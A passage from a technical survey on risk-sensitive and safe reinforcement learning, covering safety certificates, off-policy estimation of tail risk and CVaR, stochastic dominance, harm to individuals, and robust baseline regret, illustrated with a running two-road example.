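| Walking on a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest chance of exceeding the limit on every task, and the lowest reward of the three. But on the walking and PointGoal tasks, every run ended with a policy that violated the Cantelli condition, which requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. The typical mean was 6.1 standard deviations below it for walking and 5.0 for PointGoal. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that these policies exceed the limit at most 2% of the time, and the evidence that they are safe is the measured rate.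 The same figures are evidence against using critics that assume normally distributed costs, because a normal distribution with these means and variances would put the chance of exceeding the limit tens of thousands to millions of times too low.

### Certificates checked before each update

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, have the learner check a safety certificate before every update. The user first specifies an acceptable distribution of episode costs, including how many episodes should cost nothing and how many may exceed the budget. The learner compares its recent episodes with this reference and computes

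$$U = \text{risk under the reference} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the reference}$$

If $U$ is within the allowed risk, the next update increases reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. $\lambda$ sets how strict the check is and does not weight reward against cost. The distance counts missing zero-cost episodes and excess violations, and compares the costs in between using the *kernelized Stein discrepancy*. Computing this discrepancy requires only samples from the policy and the slope of the reference's log-density, so the learner does not have to fit a model to rare events.

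The basic theorem bounds a policy's true risk by the reference risk plus a constant times the policy's distance from the reference, if the constant is large enough for the chosen risk function. A second theorem states that an update keeps the risk within its limit with high probability if the policy changes little and $\lambda$ is large enough. The required $\lambda$ is proportional to the size of the policy change divided by the distance from the reference, so it grows without bound as the policy approaches the reference, which is where a safe policy should be. The check also has to work with few episodes. Chemingui and colleagues report that the method still enforced the budget with 8 to 32 cost samples per round. However, a failure that occurs in 5% of episodes would be absent from a set of 16 samples 44% of the time.

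Training ran for 10 million steps with a budget of 25 and six runs per task. In the last fifth of training on PointGoal1, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within budget, compared with 25.8% for CPO, the method it uses for its updates. The average return of the episodes within budget was 9.77 for SteinGate and 19.21 for CPO. A method that models extreme costs kept 98.8% of episodes within budget but had an average return of only 3.68.

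SteinGate caps each episode's cost at the budget before the check, so a cost of 26 and a cost of 500 count the same. A high share of episodes within budget therefore does not show that a policy is tail-safe in Tetteh and Fleming's sense. If the 1.3% of PointGoal1 episodes that went over budget had an average cost of 200, the worst tenth of all episodes would average at least 26, just above the budget.

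## Estimating a new policy's risk from logged data

Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy a hundred times in a simulator to measure its worst episodes. An operator with no reliable simulator who will not try an untested policy on the road has only the baseline policy's log. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data gathered by one policy to estimate how another would perform. Tail risk is the hardest to estimate this way, because the log must contain bad episodes that are also typical of the new policy.

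### Importance sampling

Suppose drivers following the baseline took the new road on 2% of trips, chosen at random. The candidate always takes it, so trips on the new road are 50 times as common under the candidate as in the log. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each logged trip on the new road a weight of 50 and each trip on the old road a weight of 0.

In a longer episode, the weight is the probability of the whole episode under the candidate $\pi$ divided by its probability under the policy $\pi_b$ that produced the log. Each of these is a product:

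$$\Pr{}_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t|s_t)\, P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

Both policies act in the same MDP, so the starting and transition probabilities cancel, and only the ratios of action probabilities remain:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

As with the CVaR policy gradient, this doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. The average of $w(\tau)G(\tau)$ over the log is also an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return, because $\sum_\tau \Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)\, w(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\, G(\tau)$.

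Multiplying ratios makes the method fail over long horizons. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate chooses the first with probability 0.75. The ratio is 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. An episode with the first action at every step has a weight of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325, but the baseline produces such an episode only about once in a million. An episode with ten of each action has a weight of 0.056. The estimate therefore depends on a few episodes with large weights, which the log may not contain. The average squared weight is $1.25^{20}$, or about 87, so a thousand logged episodes are about as informative as a dozen from the candidate itself. Over 200 steps, the average squared weight is about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

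A candidate policy that never randomizes has a further problem. If its action differs from the logged one at even one step, the whole episode gets a weight of zero (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*).

### A lower bound on the expected return

An operator needs to know how far an estimate could be from the truth. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a lower bound on the candidate policy's expected return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They first scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

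The usual inequalities depend on the largest value that a weighted return could take. In a 20-step version of a standard task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, that value was over a billion, but the largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts from the average the largest possible value times a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes. It gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the quantity being estimated cannot be negative.

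Thomas and colleagues avoid this by capping every weighted return at a constant $c$. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. If $Y_i$ is the capped value for episode $i$ and $V$ is the sample variance of these values, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$E_\pi[G] \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

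A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap discards too much of the average. The cap $c$ is chosen on a twentieth of the data and the bound is computed on the rest, because choosing $c$ on the same data would invalidate the guarantee. In the hill task, the best cap was about 100 and the lower bound was 0.154.

They also tested the method on an advertising simulator built from a large company's website data. The baseline policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps, and the candidate earned about 0.086. The method needed 2 million episodes to certify with 95% confidence that the candidate was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a fleet making a thousand trips a day would need more than five years to collect that many episodes. Thomas and colleagues use bounds of this kind in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* to accept or reject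 candidate policies.

Approximate methods need less data. Bootstrapping resamples the log many times and measures how much the estimate varies. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), it can make importance sampling about ten times as data-efficient, but its bounds may fail more often than the stated rate. It is a poor choice for estimating the risk of rare disasters, because resamples of a log with no accidents contain no accidents either. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) does not use episode weights. Its method finds all the value functions consistent with the logged transitions and takes the lowest and highest expected returns among them.

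### From the mean to the whole distribution

The same weights can correct the whole distribution of returns. The estimated probability that the candidate's return is at most $t$ is the weighted share of logged episodes with such a return:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{G_i \le t\}$$

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) independently proposed this estimator, the second for problems with a single decision. The weights rarely average exactly 1, so $\hat F$ can exceed 1. To prevent this, one can clip $\hat F$ at 1 or divide by the sum of the weights instead of $n$.

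$\hat F$ is then enough to calculate any risk measure that depends only on the distribution. Suppose a log has 1,000 trips, with 2% on the new road. If it contains one accident, the estimated accident probability is 50/1,000, or 5%, and the CVaR estimate at 0.1 is −14, which is correct. If it contains no accidents, which happens in 37% of such logs, the CVaR estimate is 12. If it contains two, the CVaR estimate is −40.

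For many measures, an error in the distribution translates directly into an error in the risk. Huang and colleagues show that if returns span a range $D$, then

$$|\rho(\hat F) - \rho(F)| \le L \max_t |\hat F(t) - F(t)|$$

where $L$ is $D$ for the mean and $D/\alpha$ for CVaR. No such constant exists for VaR, which can jump after a tiny change in the probabilities.

Chandak and colleagues put a confidence band around the whole curve $\hat F$. To find the lowest CVaR consistent with the band, they use the curve within it that puts the most probability on low returns. They calculate every risk measure from the same band, so the limits on all of them, including the mean, VaR and CVaR, hold simultaneously with the stated probability.

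Capping the weighted returns when estimating the probability of a bad return makes the candidate policy look safer than it is. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that capping does not carry over directly to upper bounds. One solution is to compute a lower bound on the probability of a return above $t$ and subtract it from 1.

The error of the clipped estimator is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{E[w^2]/n}$, where $E[w^2]$ is the average squared weight. Huang and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor. For CVaR they state the minimum error as being of order

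$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{E[w^2]}{n}}$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ is too large when $\alpha$ is small. If the candidate policy produced the log, every weight is 1, and bounds discussed in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) shrink as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, which is below the supposed minimum. The proof compares two similar problems and understates how easy they are to tell apart using data when bad outcomes are rare. Correcting that step gives $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, the same dependence as in Wang and colleagues' lower bound on regret. The correction doesn't change the dependence on the weights, so long horizons remain a problem.

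### How many trips a tail estimate needs

Even data from the candidate itself, with every weight equal to 1, may leave its tail risk uncertain. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated distribution is nowhere further from the true one than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this is about 0.043. Returns on the new road range from −40 to 12, so $D$ is 52. The error could be as much as 2.2 in the mean and 22 in CVaR at 0.1. If 50 of the 1,000 trips end in an accident, the band is consistent with any CVaR from about −36 to 8, so we can't tell whether the candidate's CVaR is above or below the baseline's, which is 0. Reducing the possible error in CVaR to 2 takes about 125,000 episodes.

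Sharper bounds help most when bad outcomes are rare. The inequality above holds for any distribution, so it must allow for the largest possible variance in the estimated probability, which occurs at a probability of one half. An event with a probability of 5% has about a fifth of that variance. If an operator knows that every trip returns either −40 or 12, only the accident probability $p$ needs to be estimated, since CVaR at 0.1 is then $12 - 520p$ for $p$ up to 0.1. With $p = 0.05$ and a normal approximation, the error in CVaR from 1,000 trips is about 7.

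*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* gives a bound that doesn't require knowing the possible outcomes. It applies to losses between 0 and 1, and its main term uses their CVaR instead of their range. An operator cannot use the bound directly because it depends on the true CVaR, which is unknown, but it shows how much tighter a bound could be.

| Method, with data from the candidate itself | Error in CVaR from 1,000 episodes | Episodes for an error of 2 |
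|---|---|---|
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band | 22 | 125,000 |
| Bound using the CVaR of losses | 15 | 53,000 |
| Only two possible returns, normal approximation | 7 | 12,000 |

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives bounds on this risk measure that can be computed from data. When outcomes are costs, the upper bound matters most for safety, and the paper's upper bound was significantly tighter than an earlier standard bound in most tests.

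If only 2% of logged trips took the new road, the number of trips in the last row of the table would rise from 12,000 to more than 600,000. General-purpose bounds require even more trips. Huang and colleagues' 2021 paper gives one such bound, with explicit constants, for single-decision problems. With 1,000 logged trips, it limits the error in the distribution to 2.2, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound needs about a million logged trips to reach 0.043, the limit that 1,000 of the candidate's own trips provide.

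Rarer disasters require even more data. An operator who sees no accidents needs about 30,000 trips by the candidate policy to conclude with 95% confidence that the accident probability is below one in 10,000. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports a method that estimates the full distribution from as many samples as conventional methods need for the mean. This doesn't remove the need for more data, because CVaR can magnify a small error in the estimated distribution.

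A simulator that can start from any state reduces the number of samples needed to estimate CVaR. The method in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) first runs a small pilot to find which states and actions contribute most to the uncertainty in the estimate, then takes most of its samples there. On a grid task with a cliff, this reduced the squared error by 76% compared with simulating complete episodes for the same number of steps. A short pilot can miss a rare disaster, which leaves too few samples where it occurs, so a second version also samples the states that the policy visits often. Neither version works on a fixed log, which contains only the states that the baseline reached.

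### Counting the bad outcomes

One way to estimate an accident probability from weighted data is to add up the weights of trips with accidents. Another is to add up the weights of safe trips and subtract the result from 1. The two methods give the same answer only when the weights are equal. In the log of 1,000 trips with 2% on the new road, the standard deviation of the estimated accident probability is 0.05 for the first method and 0.22 for the second. The second is noisier because the number of trips on the new road varies by chance, and nearly all of them are safe trips with a weight of 50.

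Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, work out what this costs an operator who wants to certify that at most a fraction $u$ of outcomes exceed a cost limit. Let $W$ be the largest weight, $K$ the number of candidates, $\delta$ the tolerated chance of certifying a bad one, and $\gamma$ the margin by which a safe candidate beats the limit. On a family of problems where the log rarely contains the relevant actions, the number of logged decisions needed is of order

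$$\frac{W u \log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

If the operator keeps only the weighted records of outcomes within the limit, $1-u$ replaces $u$ in the requirement. At $u = 0.01$, the requirement becomes about a hundred times as large. No analysis of those records can avoid this increase on these problems, because the records no longer show which action led to each failure.

One test of this used RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts with the answers and costs of five language models. A policy chooses which model answers each prompt, and the aim was to certify that at least 95% of prompts stay within a budget. When all five models were equally common in the log, a 90% chance of certification required about 1,900 logged prompts if the method counted outcomes over budget, and 26,700 if it counted outcomes within budget. A method that also uses the known average of the weights avoids this gap, as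 does also storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate.

The $\log(K/\delta)$ term is needed because the same data is used to choose among the candidates and to certify the choice. At 95% confidence, checking 32 candidates takes about twice as much data as checking one. In a simulation, a rule without this correction wrongly certified a policy about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. All these results are for single decisions, so they do not account for how weights grow over an episode.

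### Adding a model

Another way to estimate the candidate's returns is to fit an MDP to the log and calculate the distribution of returns in that MDP. This avoids large weights, but any error in the model carries over to the estimate. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea for mean returns, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to whole distributions.

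Let $\bar F_s(t)$ be the model's probability that the candidate's return from state $s$ is at most $t$, and let $\bar F_{s,a}(t)$ be the same probability if the first action is $a$. For each logged episode, the estimator works backwards from the last step:

$$\hat F_h(t) = \bar F_{s_h}(t) + \frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_b(a_h|s_h)} \Big[ \hat F_{h+1}\Big(\frac{t - r_h}{\gamma}\Big) - \bar F_{s_h,a_h}(t) \Big]$$

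The first term is the model's prediction. The bracket is the difference between what followed the logged action and what the model predicted for it. These corrections remove the model's error on average if the logging probabilities are correct, and they are small if the model is accurate, which leaves the weights little to magnify. In the single-decision case, when the logging probabilities must be estimated, the result still converges to the truth if either those estimates or the model does, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

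A model cannot make up for a shortage of accidents in the log. On the two-road log, even a perfect model lowers the standard deviation of the estimated accident probability only from 0.050 to 0.049 if the operator counts accidents, because nearly all the noise comes from whether the few trips on the new road happened to end in accidents. Huang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can remove this kind of noise in MDPs where each state can occur at only one step, and that theirs reaches the minimum variance when the model is perfect. Their guarantee for imperfect models is very loose. With ratios of up to 1.5 over 20 steps and a million episodes, it limits the error in a probability to about 98, although such an error can never exceed 1.

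The estimators were tested on two simulated tasks, each with up to 200 steps. In Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff. The reward is −1 for each move and −100 for falling, and the agent has a 5% chance of slipping toward the cliff. In the glucose task, a controller chooses one of six insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The reward is 1 when blood glucose is between 70 and 180, −1 when it is higher and −2 when it is lower. The logging policy mixed the candidate policy with random actions.

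In both tasks, the doubly robust estimators estimated the distribution, the mean and the average of the worst quarter of episodes more accurately than importance sampling. With very little data, the model alone could be more accurate. In Cliffwalk, where high costs are the bad outcomes, the model estimated low costs well and high costs poorly, so someone checking only its average error could miss the errors that matter for safety. Counting bad outcomes also worked far better in Cliffwalk than counting good ones.

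These tests favored the method. Cliffwalk has only 48 squares and four actions, so a few thousand episodes can produce a good model. Mixing the candidate into the logging policy also guaranteed that the log contained the candidate's actions.

### When the estimates are valid

Importance sampling first requires *coverage*, meaning that the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take in the same situation. If every logged vehicle took the old road, all the weights are zero. Thomas and colleagues scale returns so that the lowest is 0, and prove that missing actions can then only make their lower bound on the mean too cautious. Estimates of tail risk can instead be too optimistic. In the road example, adding up the weights of accidents gives a dangerously wrong accident probability of zero.

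Subtracting the weight of safe trips from 1 is noisier, but it counts everything missing from the log as an accident. In this case it gives an accident probability of 1. An operator should check that the weights average close to 1 before relying on a count of bad outcomes. An average well below 1 suggests either that the log lacks some of the candidate's actions or that a few episodes with very large weights are missing by chance.

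The logging probabilities must also be known or well estimated. Software can record them at each decision, but the probabilities with which human drivers choose roads have to be estimated. Small errors multiply over an episode. If each estimated ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a 20-step episode is about 2.7 times its correct value.

Finally, the log must include everything that influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the new road is icy on half of all days, with an accident probability of 10% on those days and 0 on the others. Drivers can see the ice, so they take the new road on 3.6% of trips on dry days and 0.4% on icy ones. If the log omits the weather, drivers appear to take the new road on 2% of trips, and the estimated accident probability is 1% instead of 5%. The candidate's estimated CVaR at 0.1 is then 6.8, which is better than the baseline's 0, but the true value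 is −14. More data would not correct this error and would make the operator more confident in the wrong estimate.

Chandak and colleagues show that this error disappears if the log contains the probability actually used at each decision. The weights are then about 28 on dry days and 250 on icy ones, and the estimate averages 5% even though the log still omits the weather. This works for automated systems that record their own probabilities, but rarely for hospital records, where doctors often act on things they don't write down.

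A valid estimate also applies only to the conditions under which the log was made. If the distribution of returns may have shifted since then by at most $\varepsilon$ at any point, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by $\varepsilon$ on each side. On the new road, allowing for a shift of 0.02 increases the possible error in CVaR at 0.1 by as much as 10.4, and a larger log does not reduce this part of the error.

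## What it means to be no worse than the baseline

An operator who has estimated a candidate's returns still has to decide what counts as no worse than the baseline. Most work on safe policy improvement uses the expected return. Galesloot and colleagues, for example, look for a policy that beats the baseline on the true MDP with high probability. Other definitions compare the tails, the whole distributions or the individual cases, and they give different answers for the two roads.

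| Requirement for the candidate | Result on the new road | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher expected return | 9.4 against 8 | Yes |
| Higher CVaR at 0.1 | −14 against 0 | No |
| Stochastic dominance | Neither road dominates the other | No |
| Limited CVaR of the shortfall | Worst tenth of trips lose 19 to 24 on average | Only if the limit is that high |
| Limited share of trips made worse | 5% of trips, by 40 or 50 each | Only if the limit is at least 5% |

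### Comparing the distributions of returns

A test of the mean accepts a policy with disastrous outcomes if gains elsewhere offset them. The new road would still pass if an accident returned −67 instead of −40. If the operator tests only CVaR, a policy that does nothing useful can pass. A vehicle that never leaves the garage has a CVaR of 0, the same as the old road's at level 0.1, so it counts as no worse than the baseline even though its mean is 0 and the old road's is 8. An operator who uses CVaR should therefore also set a minimum for the mean.

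*First-order stochastic dominance* is stricter than both. Policy $X$ dominates policy $Y$ if, for every threshold $z$, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to return $z$ or less:

$$P(X \le z) \le P(Y \le z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a classical result that this is equivalent to $X$ having at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that never falls as the return rises. A dominating policy therefore has at least as high a mean, and at least as high a CVaR at every level. The new road does not dominate the old one because 5% of its trips return −40 and the old road never returns less than 0. This would be true even if accidents happened once in a million trips. The old road does not dominate the new one either, because it never returns more than 10 and the new road usually returns 12.

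In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider dominance impractical in one respect, because it leaves many pairs of policies unranked. They replace dominance with a sum of the gaps between the two distributions at matching quantiles. In the example of the two roads, the new road is worse by 40 over the lowest 5% of quantiles, a loss of 2 (5% × 40). Its gains over the other quantiles add up to 3.4, and the difference of 1.4 is the gain in the mean.

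Their method fine-tunes a language model so that its harm scores improve on a reference model's by at least a set amount. The resulting models gave less harmful answers than models trained with a limit on the average harm score. But the constraint only sets a minimum for the gains, so the new road would meet any requirement up to 3.4 despite its accidents. To limit the worst outcomes, the constraint would have to cap the losses instead.

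### Comparing the same case under both policies

Two policies can produce similar distributions of outcomes and still give the same person very different results. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a website test in which half the users shown each version click. The new version may have changed nothing, or it may have won over the half who would not have clicked and lost the half who would have. We cannot tell which from the data, because each user sees only one version. Kallus calls the share of people made worse off by a change the *fraction negatively affected*.

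For yes-or-no outcomes, the data limit this share to a range. If a fraction $\mu_0$ of a group succeeds under the old policy and $\mu_1$ under the new one, then

$$\max(\mu_0 - \mu_1,\ 0) \;\le\; \text{share made worse} \;\le\; \min(\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_1)$$

Kallus proves that no method can narrow this range without more information about the individuals. Suppose half of all patients recover under each of two treatments. Switching from the old treatment to the new one could then make anywhere from 0 to 50% of patients worse off. If the old treatment cures 80% of men and 20% of women, and the new one cures 20% of men and 80% of women, applying the formula to each sex and averaging narrows the range to between 30% and 50%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) describes policies that keep either end of the range below a chosen limit, but only limiting the upper end guarantees that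 the true share stays below that limit.

The new road does worse than the old one on exactly 5% of trips, however the outcomes are paired, because every accident is worse than any outcome on the old road and every safe trip on the new road is better. The pairing does affect the size of the loss from an accident, which is 50 if the vehicle would have arrived on time by the old road and 40 if it would have been late.

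*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) measures that size with the CVaR of the individual differences. In the worst-affected tenth of trips, half have accidents and half gain 2. Their average loss is 24 if the accidents all happen on trips that would have been on time, and 19 if they all happen on trips that would have been late. This is a stricter test than comparing the two policies' CVaRs, which differ by only 14. Because CVaR is superadditive, a limit on the CVaR of the shortfall also limits how far the candidate's CVaR can fall below the baseline's, but the reverse does not hold.

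Even a dominating policy can harm many individuals. In one of Kallus's examples, both policies have normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1. If the new policy's mean is 0.5 higher, it dominates. But the worst-affected tenth of people lose about 2 on average if each person's two returns are uncorrelated, and about 3 if the returns are perfectly negatively correlated. In a case study of job-search counseling in France, Kallus found that a hypothetical change with a small average benefit would harm a substantial part of the population.

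These measures suit patients or jobseekers better than interchangeable trips. Suppose a second road had the same distribution of delays as the old one, and the delays on the two roads were independent. Switching to the second road would make 16% of trips worse and 16% better, but a fleet operator would have no reason to care. A patient who loses a treatment that would have worked has reason to object, even if another patient gains as much.

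### Episodes, models and datasets

Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, point out that papers apply CVaR to different random quantities. The worst tenth can be of episodes, of the models that might be true, or of the datasets the operator might have collected. The table gives an example of each on the two roads.

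| What varies | What the operator measures | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Return of one trip on the new road, with an accident probability of 5% | −14 |
| Possible models | Expected return of the new road, if the accident probability is equally likely to be 2%, 5% or 8% | 7.84 |
| Datasets | Expected return of the chosen road, if the operator switches after 20 trial trips without an accident and the true probability is 10% | 6.8 |

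In the last row, 12% of possible datasets contain no accident and lead the operator to choose the new road, so the worst 10% of datasets all lead to that choice. The second and third rows use expected returns, which average over trips, so a good CVaR over models or datasets doesn't measure how bad the worst trips are.

The choice also affects how hard a problem is. Bongole and colleagues draw an MDP from a prior distribution, let an algorithm learn in it, and take the CVaR of the algorithm's total shortfall in expected return. For problems with three states, the main term of their upper bound grows no faster than $\log(1/\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. Wang and colleagues' lower bound for learning to maximize the CVaR of returns grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. As $\alpha$ falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the logarithm grows fourfold and $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ about 32-fold.

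Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, also combine the sources of risk by taking the CVaR over the dataset and the future outcome together, with the true distribution fixed but unknown. Suppose the true accident probability is 5% and the operator again switches after 20 safe trial trips. The operator then switches for 36% of datasets, so the overall chance of an accident on the next trip is 1.8%. The combined CVaR at 0.1 is −7.2. Averaging the CVaRs of the roads chosen, −14 for 36% of datasets and 0 for the rest, gives −5.0. Accidents contribute equally to both figures, but the average is higher because it also includes safe trips on the new road, which return 12 and fill half of that road's own worst tenth. In the combined figure, the rest of the worst tenth consists of late arrivals on the old road, which return 0.

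Besbes and Rieger call the difference the *sample-risk premium*, and it can be positive even if every choice is optimal. In their example, one action always has a loss of 1, and the other has a loss of 0 with probability 3/4 or 2 with probability 1/4. Both have a CVaR of 1, measured as the average loss over the worst half of outcomes, but a rule that chooses between them based on the first observation has a combined CVaR of 1.25. In their numerical examples, the premium made up roughly 74% to 97% of the total regret of a standard method that picks the best action for the observed sample.

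The combined measure is useful for a manufacturer that retrains a policy for each of many fleets and bears the pooled losses. An operator deciding whether to deploy one finished policy already has a fixed dataset, so it needs to know the risk across that policy's episodes.

A guarantee "with 95% probability" usually also refers to datasets. It limits how often the procedure approves a policy that is worse than the baseline, but it does not mean that an approved policy has a 95% chance of being better. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates are worse than the baseline and 5% of those pass by luck. About 50 bad policies are then approved, so even if all ten good ones pass, about five out of six approved policies are worse than the baseline.

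### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues work with possible models. Let $\xi$ be one possible set of transition probabilities, $\Xi$ the set of all those consistent with the data, and $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $\xi$. With $\pi_B$ as the baseline, they look for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \big[\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big]$$

The baseline scores 0, so the maximum is never negative. If the true model is in $\Xi$, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline on average.

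The set $\Xi$ is based on a bound on the total absolute error in the estimated transition probabilities for each state and action. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, 100 observations of every state and action give an error of up to 0.51 at 95% confidence. The set is still wide, since the largest possible error is 2.

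The usual test instead requires the candidate's worst case to beat the baseline's best case:

$$\min_{\xi} \rho(\pi,\xi) \ge \max_{\xi} \rho(\pi_B,\xi)$$

The usual test compares the candidate's worst-case return with the baseline's best-case return, and these may come from different models, although only one model can be true. Petrik and colleagues illustrate the problem with two policies that pass through the same uncertain state and take the same action there, which returns −10 or 10 depending on the model. In another state, where the model is accurate, the candidate earns 1 more than the baseline. The candidate's return is thus −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The usual test rejects the candidate because −9 is less than 10, and it would also reject the baseline if the baseline were compared with itself. The max-min formula accepts the candidate because it compares the two policies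 within the same model, and the candidate is better by exactly 1 in either model.

Maximizing the worst-case return without reference to the baseline can also produce a poor policy. *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) gives an example in which the best controller setting could be above or below the current one. Maximizing the worst-case return led to a controller that hardly reacts, while minimizing baseline regret kept the current controller. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, when learning from logs, optimizing the worst-case return improves on the policy behind the data only for some settings of the caution parameter, whereas optimizing the worst-case difference in return from that policy never does worse than it at any setting, under the paper's assumptions.

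The best policy for the max-min problem may have to randomize. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, two models are possible, and an improved policy can take either of two actions in the first state.

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Smallest gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

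Action 1 helps only in model 1 and action 2 helps only in model 2, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss in each episode gains 1/2 on average in both models. An operator who tossed the coin once and then used the same action in every episode might gain nothing.

The max-min problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard. In an ordinary robust MDP, an algorithm can find the worst transitions one state at a time. Here the same transitions affect both policies, so making a state worse for the candidate may also make it worse for the baseline. Whether that widens the gap between the two policies depends on the transitions chosen in other states.

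Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the transitions after the baseline's own actions as known. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so the algorithm only has to maximize the candidate's worst-case return, which takes polynomial time. They rely on the baseline's log to cover those actions well, and argue that errors in the estimated transitions tend to affect both policies alike. In the example with returns of −10 and 10, the approximation finds the right policy.

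This gives up part of the guarantee. A candidate may often send vehicles to a junction that the baseline rarely reaches, and then take the baseline's action there. The approximation treats that action's results as known, even if the log has only a handful of examples.

In a simulated website problem, with results averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, while solving the estimated MDP as if it were correct could do much worse than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most tests of a battery that buys and sells energy, though each result is an average over only five runs. That task suits the approximation because the physics of the battery is well known and only the prices are uncertain.

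Baseline regret favors the current policy when the evidence is ambiguous. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that, for single decisions, the best unrestricted policy under this criterion keeps the baseline's choice wherever the effect of changing it could be positive or negative. A harmful baseline can therefore remain in use until the evidence is clearer.

*ARMOR* (2022) shows that running the method again with the learned policy as the new reference gives no further guaranteed improvement if the set of models stays the same. The learned policy already maximizes the worst-case gain over the original reference. If another policy beat it in every model, that policy would have a larger worst-case gain over the original reference, and the first run would have selected it.

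All these guarantees concern the expected return, so an operator who knows that the accident probability is exactly 5% and minimizes robust baseline regret would still choose the new road.

### When the reward is uncertain

Petrik and colleagues assume that the rewards are known, but people may find it hard to assign a numerical reward to an accident. Some systems therefore infer the reward from demonstrations, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and a policy that is good under one may be terrible under another.

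Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss that could result. They sample reward functions in proportion to how well each explains the demonstrations. For each sample $R$, they compute the *policy loss*, the gap between the best possible expected return and the policy's own:

$$\text{loss}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

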